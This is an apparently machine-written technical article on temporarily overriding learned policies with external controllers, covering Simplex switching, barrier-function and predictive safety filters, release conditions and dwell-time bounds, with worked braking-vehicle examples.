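# Temporarily Overriding a Learned Policy with an External Controller: Safety and Reliability

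## What it means to override a learned policy for a limited time

A learned policy is a trained rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an agent's next action from what it observes. In a temporary override, an external controller supplies the actions for a while, and then the policy resumes. The controller may be a verified braking routine, a language model or a person with a joystick. Engineers use overrides to prevent collisions, and robot researchers also use them to free a policy that has got stuck. An override can achieve its immediate goal and still make the overall result worse, because the policy has to continue from whatever state the controller leaves the agent in.

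### State, action, policy and step

A small wheeled robot that carries parcels along a hospital corridor illustrates the basic terms. The state is the robot's position, heading and speed, along with what is in front of it. Its sensors measure these ten times a second. The action is a steering angle and a speed for the next tenth of a second, and one round of observing and acting is a step. The policy assigns an action to each state or, more generally, a probability to each available action. Real sensors capture only part of the state, so in practice the policy works from this partial information, called an observation.

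The usual mathematical setting adds a reward, a number that scores each step. The robot earns 1 when the parcel arrives and 0 otherwise. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines the value of a state under a policy as the expected sum of future rewards when the agent starts there and follows that policy. A discount rate γ between 0 and 1 shrinks later rewards. If γ is 1, the value of a state for the parcel robot is the probability that it delivers from there.

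### Four choices

Anyone designing an override must specify four things. The trigger is the condition that starts it, such as an obstacle less than a metre ahead. The external controller is whatever supplies the replacement actions. Engineers usually call it a backup controller if it is simple and they trust it to keep the system safe. The override horizon is the longest the override may last, say 30 steps, or three seconds. The release condition is what must be true before the policy regains control, such as two metres of clear floor and the robot facing along the corridor.

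Sutton and colleagues formalized much the same structure, which they called an option. An option has a set of states in which it may begin, its own policy, and a termination condition that gives the probability of stopping in each state. It can also have a timeout, but then the decision to stop depends on how long the option has run as well as on the current state. They had in mind skills such as opening a door. An option is only available in its starting states, whereas a safety trigger usually compels the switch, but the same mathematics applies to both.

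All four choices appear in RoboHarness-Zero, a system that Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe in *Body and Soul*. Its policy is a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A separate general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra in the main tests, supervises the policy. When the policy is Xiaomi-Robotics-1, the supervisor normally checks progress every 160 control steps, or eight seconds of simulated motion. While the gripper approaches an object, progress can mean that its estimated distance to the target has fallen at least 2 cm below the previous minimum.

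If progress stalls for too long, the supervisor first rewords the instruction. This is not an override, because the policy still chooses every movement. After two verified physical failures, the supervisor may take over the arm for a limited number of steps, using short programs it writes on the spot. It then checks a fresh observation and returns control to the policy. A trial run of the policy alone determines how long the supervisor waits and how many steps its takeover may last.

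### Replacing, correcting and blending

In a full replacement, the policy's command has no effect during the override. In the Simplex architecture, for example, a monitor switches between an untrusted high-performance controller and a backup controller.

A safety filter is less drastic because it checks every proposed action and changes it only where safety requires. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines a perfect filter as one that always outputs a safe action and leaves already safe actions unchanged. An action is "safe" here if it keeps the system within the largest set of states in which some controller could keep it indefinitely. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, use a common practical form. At each step, their filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the action closest to the policy's proposal that satisfies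 a collision constraint. If the parcel robot's policy steers 10 degrees left and 7 degrees is the most that clears the wall, the filter outputs 7 degrees.

Switching and filtering are not sharply distinct. A filter that commands full braking for two seconds has in effect replaced the policy for that time. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, treat both as branches of one engineering method, in which a backup controller "replaces or modifies" the main controller's input when safety requires it.

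Blending mixes the policy's command with the external controller's. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for teaching robots through human corrections, the executed action is (1 − α) times the person's action plus α times the policy's. The policy has full control at α = 1 and the person has it at α = 0, so full replacement is an extreme case of blending. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) likewise treats switching as blending with a weight that jumps between 0 and 1.

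*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that a linear blend of two safe inputs can produce an unsafe path. Suppose the policy steers 30 degrees left around a pillar directly ahead, and the controller steers 30 degrees right. With equal weights, the robot drives straight into the pillar. A safety proof for a backup controller therefore does not automatically cover a blend that includes its commands.

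### How an override ends

A fixed timer is the simplest way to end an override. It is predictable and guarantees that the controller cannot keep control forever, but it ends the override regardless of the robot's state. After three seconds, the parcel robot may be back in the middle of the corridor or halfway through a turn. A release condition depends on the state, but it requires a reliable test. With a manual release, a person decides when the override ends. Hobbs and colleagues describe all three as ways to end a latched override, which stays on after the original trigger has cleared. Designers can also combine them, for example by testing the release condition at every step and calling a person if it is still not met at the time limit.

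Returning control to the policy too readily causes chattering, or rapid switching between the policy and the controller. One remedy is a dwell time, a minimum period for which a controller must stay in charge. Another is to use different criteria for switching to the controller and switching back. *AutoIntervene* (2026), a monitor for robots with a human operator on call, calibrates a separate criterion for each switch. With a single threshold, a small rise in the warning score just after the policy resumes control could immediately switch control back to the operator.

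A release condition does not have to check the policy or the state. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built SURE-Act, a controller for language-model agents that use software tools. It picks the kind of action the agent takes next, such as asking the user or searching. After it proposes the same kind three times in a row, it stops intervening for the rest of the task. This rule limits how much the controller interferes but does not test whether the agent is ready to continue.

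A temporary override also differs from a shutdown, after which nobody intends the policy to resume by itself. This distinction matters for machinery. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, lists the standard categories of stop: cutting power immediately, stopping under control and then cutting power, or stopping under control with the power left on. One standard for robots that share a workspace with people permits automatic resumption after a monitored stop, under defined conditions. Stopping is not always safe, since a legged robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over.

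### Frozen policies and policies that are still learning

A frozen policy's parameters no longer change, so an override can affect its later behaviour only through the situation the override leaves behind, including anything the policy keeps in memory. If the parcel robot returned to the same state with the same memory, its policy would choose exactly as before.

An override may also change a policy that is still learning. In *LLM-Mediated Guidance of MARL Systems*, Siedler and Gemp (2025) let a language model overwrite the actions of learning agents in a simulated wildfire task, in windows of up to 300 steps. The agents may then learn to take the controller's actions on their own, or they may come to rely on the controller. The calculation below assumes a frozen policy.

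### The value of an override

Suppose the controller acts for k steps from state s₀ and the policy then resumes in state sₖ. Write V(s) for the policy's own value in state s. The value of the override is

E[ r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ + γᵏV(sₖ) ],

where E means the expected value and r₁ to rₖ are the rewards collected under the controller. This is the value that Sutton and colleagues derive for an option followed by a given policy, and it also holds when k is random. The override improves on leaving the policy alone if the result exceeds V(s₀).

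The last term is easy to get wrong because it contains the value of the handover state under the policy, which may be far below its value under the controller.

Suppose a trolley blocks the corridor, and the parcel robot's policy would deliver with probability 0.60 without an override. The controller gets the robot past the trolley with probability 0.95, but leaves it close to the wall and at an angle, and from there the policy delivers with probability only 0.50. With γ = 1, and counting a failure by the controller as a failure of the task, the override succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475. The override therefore lowers the success rate by 12.5 percentage points, and even a controller that always got the robot past the trolley would raise it only to 0.50 if it left the robot in the same position.

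To break even, the policy would need a success rate of about 0.63 from the handover state (0.60 ÷ 0.95). Handing control back later might achieve that. If the controller spent another second straightening the robot, and the policy then delivered with probability 0.80, the override would succeed 76% of the time (0.95 × 0.80).

An override can be worth using for safety even if it makes delivery less likely. Liu and colleagues use a utility that subtracts penalties for cost and for critical errors from the probability of success. Suppose the policy alone hits someone with probability 0.10 and the override reduces this to 0.01. The original override, with its success rate of 0.475, is then worth using if a collision counts for more than about 1.4 times as much as a delivery. Most collisions with hospital patients would easily exceed that threshold.

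*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, 2026) measures the same effect in chess, with human players in place of the policy. It compares two ways of replacing a single move. The first uses the move chosen by Stockfish, a very strong chess engine that assumes excellent play afterwards. The second uses the move after which someone of the player's rating would do best, according to a model trained on human games. In simulations from 500,000 positions, the second method won more often at every rating, by over 2% for weak players (rated 800) and about 0.3% for strong ones (2400).

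The researchers then had 20 people play 600 games from positions that followed such moves. Players rated below 2000 did significantly better with the moves chosen for them than with Stockfish's, while the strongest players did equally well with either. The model had already predicted a gap of at least 20% in these positions, so the experiment is much stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size in ordinary play. In further simulations, the advantage reversed when replacements became frequent, presumably because the player's own weaknesses matter less when the controller makes more of the moves.

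Measuring the value directly requires running both continuations from the same state. Liu and colleagues did this in software by copying the environment at 1,036 decision points. In each copy, they forced one permitted kind of action for one turn and then let the frozen agent finish, which gave 3,115 outcomes. They ran each action only once, so each outcome is a rough estimate of the expected value. Each measurement also covers a single override followed by the original policy, so it no longer applies if the controller steps in again later.

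### Distribution shift

One likely reason the policy would do worse after the trolley is out of the way is distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy was trained on and those it is used in. Many robot policies learn by imitating demonstrations. If every demonstration runs down the middle of the corridor, the training data contain almost no examples of a robot beside the wall and facing it at an angle.

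Overrides can cause this shift themselves. Huang and colleagues describe how a safety filter executes an action missing from the demonstrations, which leads to an unfamiliar state where the policy's next action is unreliable. Small corrections can add up in this way. The new state may be recoverable, meaning that the backup controller can keep the system safe from then on, and still be a poor place for the policy to resume its task.

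Distribution shift is only one possible cause of failure after a handover. The state may be familiar to the policy but difficult, or the controller may have pushed an object out of reach. The robot may also be following outdated commands. Many vision-language-action models predict a batch of actions at once, and a batch computed before the override no longer fits the robot's position. More varied training data might help with unfamiliar states, but outdated commands need to be discarded, and an object out of reach needs to be moved. An override can also help the policy by returning the robot to a state much like those in its training data.

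### What each kind of evidence can show

A proof covers every case that meets its assumptions, including untested ones. It no longer applies if the real machine's dynamics, sensing or timing differ from those assumed, and a proof of safety does not show whether the policy can finish its task. Training experiments can show how overrides change what a policy learns, though results from simulation depend on the simulated physics.

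Robot tests include real friction and delays, but often have too few trials to support firm conclusions. Gao and colleagues calculate that 10 successes in 20 trials leave a margin of error of about 22 percentage points either way, and that even 20 out of 20 is compatible with a true success rate of 83%. Distinguishing success rates of 0.60 and 0.70 takes roughly 356 independent trials of each policy, at a 5% significance level and 80% power. By the same calculation, detecting the drop from 0.60 to 0.475 in the parcel example would take about 250 trials each with and without the override.

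Paired comparisons run the same starting situations with and without supervision, and can require fewer trials. They also separate two effects that an average hides. Retention is the share of the tasks a policy completes alone that it still completes under supervision, and the rescue rate is the share of the tasks it fails alone that are successes under supervision. These results apply to the policy, controller and tasks tested. Studies with people can measure how quickly and how well a human takes over, but participants in a short experiment may be more alert than someone on a long shift. Records of vehicles in service capture real conditions and rare events, but seldom show what would have happened without intervention.

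## Proofs that the backup controller can keep the system safe

Safety proofs for overrides usually assume that the policy may take any action the motors and brakes allow, because a large neural network is very hard to verify directly. The proofs focus on the backup controller instead. If the backup can keep the system safe from its current state, and a monitor always switches to it before the backup loses that ability, the system stays safe whatever the policy does.

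### From software upgrades to neural networks

Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University originally developed the Simplex architecture to replace software in factories while they were running. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe plants that kept outdated control programs because a faulty change could halt production. Running the program on several computers and taking a majority vote did not solve the problem. The new version was always outvoted until engineers installed it on a majority of the computers, and then the vote could no longer block its bugs.

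Simplex lets a new program run alongside a trusted safety controller. The two can give different outputs, as long as both meet the same safety requirements. In a demonstration, the program controlled an inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor has to keep balanced upright. Audience members rewrote the program while it was running and inserted any bugs they liked. Their changes could improve the balancing but not degrade it.

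*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a slow one that engineers have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list, then check in a single pass that the result is in order. If the check fails or a timer runs out, the slow program sorts the list.

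Steering and braking commands often have no such check, but the monitor can predict the state a command would lead to and reject the command if the simple controller could not stabilise the system from there. Sha cites the Boeing 777, whose complex main flight software should stay within the conditions that a simpler secondary controller, based on the older 747's, can handle. Sha had already described this switch between a high-assurance and a high-performance controller in a 2001 paper, according to Crenshaw's doctoral thesis (2008).

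The high-performance controller is now often a neural network, as in the Neural Simplex Architecture, which *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) lists among the adaptations of Sha's design. Each control cycle runs as follows:

1. The sensors measure the state, and the network proposes an action.
2. The monitor tests whether the backup could still keep the system safe if the network acted for one more step.
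3. If so, the network's action goes to the motors. Otherwise the backup's action does.

In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) run the network under an ordinary operating system and keep the monitor, the backup and the motor commands in a separate real-time environment on the same chip. The monitor can therefore still switch to the backup if the network's software crashes, misses a deadline or comes under attack. They built this for a pendulum and a wheeled rover. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose a similar safeguard for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models.

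### Recoverable states and the switching test

A state can satisfy every safety rule and still lead inevitably to an accident. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies the rules. The recoverable set R contains only admissible states from which the backup controller keeps all future states inside R.

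Engineers can sometimes derive a formula for R in advance. For complicated systems, it may be easier to simulate the backup from the current state and check that it safely reaches a condition it can maintain indefinitely. For example, a ground vehicle can stop, a fixed-wing aircraft can circle, and a spacecraft can enter a safe orbit. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this simulation does not require a map of the whole safe region, but it becomes more sensitive to noise as it gets longer.

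The switching test determines whether the system could leave R before the next check. The monitor can test either the action the policy proposes or the worst action physically possible. Testing the proposed action gives the policy more freedom. Mehmood and colleagues use the worst-case test, which needs no information about the policy.

The safety proof is a short induction. Suppose the system starts in R and is still in R at step t.

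- If the test passes, the policy acts. The test has already established that the state at step t + 1 will be in R.
- If the test fails, the backup acts. By the definition of R, the state at step t + 1 is again in R.

The system is therefore in R at every step, and every state in R is admissible. The proof does not depend on how the policy works, so engineers can retrain or replace the policy without a new proof. It also holds however often control switches between the policy and the backup controller, so it cannot be used to determine how long an override should last.

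### A braking example

Consider a vehicle heading straight for a wall at 10 m/s. Its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s², and the monitor checks the state every 0.1 seconds. The policy can accelerate at up to 2 m/s².

Stopping from speed v at deceleration b takes a distance of v²/2b, which is 10 m here. The recoverable states at this speed are therefore those with a gap of at least 10 m. But a monitor that waited until the gap reached 10 m could switch too late, because the policy might accelerate for a whole step before the next check. In that step the vehicle would cover

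10 × 0.1 + ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 1.01 m

and reach 10.2 m/s, from which it needs 10.2²/10 ≈ 10.40 m to stop. The override must start once the gap falls below about 11.41 m.

If the gap is 12 m, the test passes. If the policy then accelerates as hard as it can, the gap shrinks to 10.99 m, the next test fails, and the backup stops the vehicle 0.59 m from the wall. With a trigger at 10 m, the policy could accelerate from a gap of 10.5 m and leave only 9.49 m at the next test. The vehicle would need 10.40 m to stop, so it would hit the wall at about 3 m/s. More frequent checks reduce the required margin. With a check every hundredth of a second, the threshold drops to about 10.14 m.

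### Barrier-function filters

Full switching does nothing until the threshold and then brakes as hard as it can. A barrier-function filter can intervene earlier and more gently. It uses a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero on its boundary. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. At each moment the filter chooses the action u that solves

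minimise ‖u − u_policy‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The inequality limits how fast the safety margin may shrink. The limit tightens as h approaches zero, and at zero the margin may not shrink at all.

For the braking vehicle, h can be the gap minus the stopping distance. With α(h) = γh, the inequality becomes an upper limit on acceleration:

acceleration ≤ 5 × (γh/v − 1).

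If γ is 1 per second and the speed is 10 m/s, the filter allows the policy's full 2 m/s² at a gap of 24 m or more. At 20 m it allows no acceleration, at 15 m it requires braking at 2.5 m/s², and at 10 m it requires the full 5 m/s². Setting γ to 10 delays the first intervention until the gap is 11.4 m, but makes the braking much sharper.

The barrier proof assumes that the filter acts continuously. If the filter updates only every 0.1 seconds, a vehicle that accelerates for one step from 11.4 m, just below the 11.41 m threshold for switching, ends up with about 1 cm less than it needs to stop. A real filter therefore needs an extra margin for the time between updates.

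The choice of h matters more, because if h were just the gap, its rate of change would be −v, which does not depend on the present acceleration, and the inequality could not make the filter brake. *SAFTER* (Cinun and Hu, 2026) makes the general point that an action can be safe now but leave too little braking power to avoid a later collision. Its filter for a four-legged robot therefore tests a stopping manoeuvre at 20 future moments against obstacles in 120 directions. The filter combines the resulting 2,400 conditions, along with conditions on the final state and the commands, into a single inequality with an explicit solution.

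Sometimes no action satisfies the inequality. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) examines how this happens when safety conditions conflict with the motors' limits, and derives tests for ruling it out in linear systems. The braking filter avoids the problem because its limit never requires braking harder than 5 m/s² as long as h is at least zero.

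### Predictive filters

A predictive safety filter always keeps a safe backup plan. *Linear model predictive safety certification for learning-based control* (2018) describes an early version. The filter predicts the state that the policy's proposed action would lead to, then searches for a sequence of backup actions that leads safely from there to a terminal set. The terminal set is a small set of states in which a simple controller can keep the system safe indefinitely. If the search succeeds, the filter applies the policy's action and stores the new plan. Otherwise, it applies the next action from the plan it already has.

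This works for much the same reason as the switching proof. The filter lets the policy act only when there is a complete plan for what follows, and a plan remains valid after the system carries out its first action. When the plan ends, the system is in the terminal set and the simple controller takes over. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) explains later versions, which adjust the proposed action as little as possible when that action has no safe continuation.

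For the braking vehicle, the terminal set can be the states in which the vehicle is standing still in front of the wall. At a gap of 12 m, the filter lets the policy accelerate because the vehicle can still stop from 10.2 m/s within the remaining 10.99 m. Stopping takes 2.04 seconds, so the plan needs 21 steps. If the filter could plan only 10 steps ahead, it could not find a plan to stop from any speed above 5 m/s, and it would have to keep the vehicle at or below that speed even with a kilometre of clear road.

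### Switching and filtering compared

| | Full switching | Barrier filter | Predictive filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Jumps from the policy's action to the backup's | Usually gradual, depending on tuning | Often small corrections, but can jump to the stored plan |
| Computing at each step | A quick check if R is known in advance, otherwise a simulation | A small optimisation | An optimisation over the whole plan |
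| Conservatism | Depends on how much of R engineers can certify | Depends on the barrier and its tuning | Depends on the planning horizon and terminal set |

In the braking example, a switch instantly changes the acceleration from +2 to −5 m/s². Hobbs and colleagues warn that these jumps can wear out machinery and make passengers uncomfortable, and they describe optimisation-based filters as a way to eliminate chattering. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, however, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) criticise barrier filters for chattering near the boundary, where small fluctuations repeatedly turn the constraint on and off.

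Both can be right, depending on the tuning and the sensors. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, give conditions under which a small change in the state changes the filter's output by at most a proportional amount, though the ratio can be large. In the braking example, a 10 cm error in the measured gap shifts the acceleration limit by 0.05 m/s² with γ = 1 and by 0.5 m/s² with γ = 10. Passengers would notice the larger shift if the measurement fluctuated ten times a second.

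The gentler setting gives the policy less freedom, since it starts restricting it at 24 m instead of about 11.4 m. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to choose between the two by converting a safe set that engineers have already computed into a barrier with a single parameter for how early the filter acts. Predictive filters avoid computing the whole safe set, but for nonlinear systems they must solve a much harder optimisation before every action.

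### When the assumptions fail

All of these proofs depend on a correct model. Suppose the road is wet and the brakes deliver only 4 m/s² instead of 5. Stopping from 10 m/s now takes 12.5 m, so a vehicle that starts braking at 11.41 m hits the wall at about 3 m/s. Designing for the weaker brakes moves the threshold to about 14.0 m, so the policy loses 2.6 m of room even when the road is dry. In *Predictive control barrier functions*, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021) note that even a minor deviation from the model can also leave a predictive filter with no valid plan. They add a second optimisation with relaxed constraints, which always has a solution and steers the system back to states where the original filter works.

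Sensor errors have a similar effect. If the range sensor reads half a metre too far, the override can begin half a metre too late for the vehicle to stop, and it hits the wall at about 2.2 m/s. Raising the threshold by 0.5 m would cover that error, but no fixed margin covers an obstacle that the sensor misses. Some failures can make the backup itself dangerous. The F-16 fighter's automatic ground-collision system normally rolls the aircraft level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the system has to check its navigation data first, because a faulty reading could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull into the ground.

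If the brakes respond 0.2 seconds after the monitor's decision and the vehicle keeps accelerating in the meantime, the threshold rises from 11.41 m to about 14.33 m. A known maximum delay is easy to include in the proof, but the proof no longer holds if a delay ever exceeds that maximum. This is one reason Nesti and colleagues keep the monitor separate from the neural network's software, whose running time varies considerably.

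Finally, the backup must be sound. A braking routine with a programming error may fail at any distance, and a correct one prevents only the accidents its designers considered. For example, hard braking keeps the vehicle from hitting the wall but may cause the car behind to hit the vehicle. The backup may also fail because it shares a fault with the policy. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), which extends the Simplex idea from control to perception, notes that duplicating a component gives little protection against design errors and recommends using different algorithms or sensors.

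### Safe regions built at run time

Jäger and colleagues used a delivery robot that had to stay within 1 m of its path to test how much the model matters. Their main aim was to make switching less conservative. The region from which a backup can recover depends on how sharply the path bends, and a region valid for every bend is small, so they precomputed a separate region for each range of curvature. This took about 100 minutes for each version of the backup. While driving, the robot estimates the curvature ahead and combines only the regions that apply.

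They also used two backup controllers, one limited to 1 m/s and the other to 1.5 m/s. The policy may continue as long as either could recover from the predicted state. In 1,000 simulated runs with each set-up, the researchers reversed the policy's steering for three seconds. Having both backups let the policy stray slightly farther from the path before the override began, an average of 0.44 m, compared with 0.41 m for the slower backup alone and 0.39 m for the faster one. The largest deviation in any run was 0.98 m, so predicting a single step of 0.05 seconds was enough, as the theory requires.

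The same test failed in a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, where the robot strayed by up to 3.3 m. On the real robot, one-step prediction led to violations with every set-up, and the robot strayed by up to 11.4 m. Predicting ten steps ahead still allowed three violations in 43 interventions when both backups were available. Predicting 15 steps ahead allowed none in 70 interventions across all set-ups, and the robot stayed within 0.69 m of its path.

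The longer prediction worked as a safety margin, but the researchers found its length by experiment. The proof covers only the simplified model, and 70 successful interventions are compatible with a violation rate of about 5%, if they were independent. In a final test, a neural network trained on human driving completed three runs on an urban track with 12-step prediction. It stayed within 0.42 m of the path and needed about one brief override per run. The checks took 0.03 milliseconds on average and at most 4.1 milliseconds of the 50-millisecond control period.

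### Several agents with their own switches

When several robots share a space, whether one can recover depends on what the others do. Mehmood and colleagues give each robot its own policy, backup and monitor, and define recoverability for pairs. Two robots are in a recoverable state if they could both brake and still keep the minimum distance. With closing speed Δv and maximum deceleration a for each robot, this requires

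distance − (Δv)²/4a ≥ minimum distance.

The method divides each pair's safety constraint into two halves, without negotiation between the robots. A robot under backup control must satisfy its half for every neighbour, and a robot still under its policy's control must pass a worst-case test for the next step. If every pair remains recoverable, so does the whole group, and the induction works as before.

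The researchers simulated 15 robots flocking together for 50 seconds from the same starting positions, once with switching to the backup controllers and once without. Without switching, robots repeatedly came closer than the 2 m minimum before the flock settled after about 40 seconds. With switching, no pair came that close, and the flock settled after about 18 seconds. The backups were in control for only 2.47% of the time. The safety guarantee has to come from the proof, because a single pair of runs only illustrates the method.

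That proof assumes that all robots use the system, make their decisions simultaneously and measure their neighbours' positions and speeds accurately. They must also detect each other early enough to stop. Two of these robots approaching head-on at 2.5 m/s each need 1.25 m to stop, so they must begin braking at least 3.25 m apart. They close by 0.5 m per step, so their detection range of 4 m is just enough. With a range of 3.6 m, they might first detect each other at 3.1 m, too late to stop at a safe distance. The proof also requires that a robot can always find an action that satisfies all its constraints at once, which may be impossible in a crowd.

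Simplex can also combine different kinds of agent. In *GURU* (2026), a system for engineering and operations, learned agents make proposals, validated programs such as a detect-and-avoid algorithm are the trusted alternative, and a rules engine selects between them.

### Safety does not guarantee finishing the task

A vehicle that stops in front of the wall and never reaches its destination on the other side still satisfies the safety proof. Filters can cause the same problem without an explicit stop. Suppose a robot's goal lies directly behind a wide pillar. The policy commands it straight ahead, the filter removes the forward motion, and neither makes it turn. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) studies such unwanted resting points, along with cases where the system circles endlessly or drifts away without limit.

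Designers can add a separate guarantee of progress. *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds one to predictive filters, so that a driver-assistance system, for example, also converges to its intended path.

*A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (Bolychev, Malaniya et al., 2025) describes a wrapper for any trained policy that comes with an estimate of its own future reward. The wrapper also needs a fallback controller that reaches the goal from every starting state with probability at least 1 − ε. It stores the highest estimate so far. If the current estimate exceeds the stored one by at least a fixed amount ν, the policy acts and the wrapper stores the new estimate. Otherwise the fallback usually acts, but the policy still acts with a probability that shrinks over time.

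The proof depends on limiting how often the policy can act. The policy's estimate has an upper limit and each new record is at least ν higher than the last, so the number of records is finite. For example, if the estimate can rise by at most 100 and ν is 0.01, there can be at most 10,000 records. The probability of giving the policy an extra chance to act shrinks fast enough that the number of extra chances is also finite, with probability 1. From some point on, the fallback therefore acts alone and reaches the goal with its original probability.

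Bolychev and colleagues tested the wrapper on two simulated balancing tasks, with 30 trials of each version at several stages of the policy's training. The version that gave the policy no extra chances to act reached the goal every time. Versions that gave it extra chances sometimes failed when the policy was poorly trained, because the trials ended before the guarantee could take effect. In the middle setting, the policy's probability of acting without a new record started at 50% and was still 45% after 1,000 steps, the length of the longer trials.

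The wrapper has no rule against entering dangerous states on the way to the goal. Under further assumptions, it limits how far the system can stray from the goal, but an obstacle may lie within that distance. It guarantees success by eventually replacing the policy permanently, so the proof does not show that the policy could finish the task after regaining control.

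## Proofs and conditions for giving control back

In the original Simplex design, the backup controller stayed in charge after an override until someone manually re-enabled the main controller (Phan, Grosu et al., *Neural Simplex Architecture*, 2019). A temporary override needs an automatic release condition, and the switching proof does not provide one.

### What goes wrong with a timer

Suppose the vehicle in the braking example has a policy that always accelerates at 2 m/s², and every override lasts exactly one second. The first override starts when the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s, 11.41 m from the wall. One second of full braking carries the vehicle 7.5 m forward and slows it to 5 m/s, so the policy resumes control 3.91 m from the wall.

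The switching test passes there because, after one step of acceleration, the gap would be 3.40 m and the vehicle, moving at 5.2 m/s, could stop in 2.70 m. The policy therefore acts for 0.1 seconds. After a second step of acceleration, the gap would be 2.87 m and the stopping distance 2.92 m, so the next test fails and the override starts again.

This rapid switching is called chattering, and it makes the acceleration jump from −5 to +2 m/s² and back within a tenth of a second. The vehicle never hits the wall, but after four overrides it stops about 1 cm away from it, and the backup keeps control permanently.

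This happens because braking does not rebuild the safety margin, which is the gap minus the stopping distance. The margin is 1.41 m when the override starts and still 1.41 m when it ends, because full braking shortens the gap and the stopping distance by the same amount. One step of acceleration from speed v uses up 0.14v + 0.014 m of the margin. At 5 m/s that is 0.71 m, so the margin covers one such step but not two. The override helps only by lowering the speed, so that each later acceleration step uses less of the margin.

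A longer timer would work better here, but the right length depends on the situation. When Jäger and colleagues tested their delivery robot on circular paths, one backup needed an average of 2.0 seconds to bring the robot back on a gentle curve and 12.7 seconds on the sharpest. Those averages come from only six and four overrides, respectively, but a timer set for the gentle curve would have returned control too early on the sharpest.

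### Separate thresholds and dwell times

If the threshold for returning control is stricter than the one for taking it, engineers call the difference between them hysteresis.

For the delivery robot, Jäger and colleagues use an energy-like function V that falls as the robot settles onto its path. The backup has a certified region where V is at most c, and control returns to the policy once V is at most αc, with α between 0 and 1. In simulation, changing α from 0.8 to 1.0 had no consistent effect, probably because the certified region already lay well inside the switching boundary. Jäger and colleagues argue that no dwell time is necessary inside the certified region because V keeps falling under the backup controllers. The policy may make V rise again, however, so safety after control returns still depends on the switching test.

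Designers can also require the condition to hold for a set time, so that a single chance sensor reading does not end the override. In *ELEVATE* (2026), a system for four-legged robots with an arm, the robot switches from a controlled descent back to its walking controller only after its tilt has stayed within 0.20 radians and every joint speed has stayed below 1.0 radian per second for 0.3 seconds.

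In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025), a learned path-following policy regains control only if the one-step switching test passes and a minimum dwell time has elapsed. These conditions limit how often control can switch, but they do not ensure that the policy can keep control. With a dwell time of one second, the braking vehicle would return control at the same moment as with the timer.

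Dwell times are riskier when they also apply to the policy. *SL1-Simplex* (Mao, Gu and colleagues, 2020), a design for self-driving cars, imposes a minimum dwell time on every controller and vehicle model to rule out infinitely many switches in a finite time. If the braking vehicle's policy were guaranteed one second of control after the first override, the vehicle would hit the wall after 0.69 seconds at 6.4 m/s. A guaranteed period for the policy is therefore safe only if the switching test covers the whole period in advance.

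### The average dwell-time bound

Switching can make a system unstable even if each controller is stable by itself. Control theory provides a bound on how slow the switching must be to prevent this. Each controller i needs its own energy-like function Vᵢ, called a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target state and positive elsewhere. Two numbers then determine the bound:

- λ is the rate at which the energy decays. While controller i is in charge, dVᵢ/dt ≤ −λVᵢ.
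- μ is the largest factor by which the energy can jump at a switch. For any two controllers and any state, Vᵢ ≤ μVⱼ.

The switched system is stable if the average time τ between switches satisfies

τ > ln(μ)/λ.

Hafstein and Tanwani (2023), in *Linear Programming based Lower Bounds on Average Dwell-Time via Multiple Lyapunov Functions*, state this result for linear systems, writing α for the decay rate λ. The result holds because the energy shrinks by a factor of at least e^(λτ) over a period τ, and the next switch multiplies it by at most μ. The energy therefore falls overall if e^(λτ) is greater than μ.

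With μ = 4 and λ = 0.5 per second, the bound is ln(4)/0.5 ≈ 2.8 seconds. If the controllers switch every 3 seconds, the energy falls by at least 11% from one switch to the next. If they switch every 2 seconds, it could grow by up to 47%. The bound is sufficient but not necessary, so the energy may still fall with faster switching, and better-chosen functions Vᵢ may give a lower bound.

An average dwell time of τ means that any interval of length L contains at most N₀ + L/τ switches, where the constant N₀, the chatter bound, allows for occasional bursts. In *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time* (1999), Hespanha and Morse proved that a long enough average is sufficient for stability, whatever the value of N₀. They also showed that hysteresis can produce such an average. Their supervisor changes controllers only when another controller's error score is better by a factor of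 1 + h, and the guaranteed average grows with ln(1 + h).

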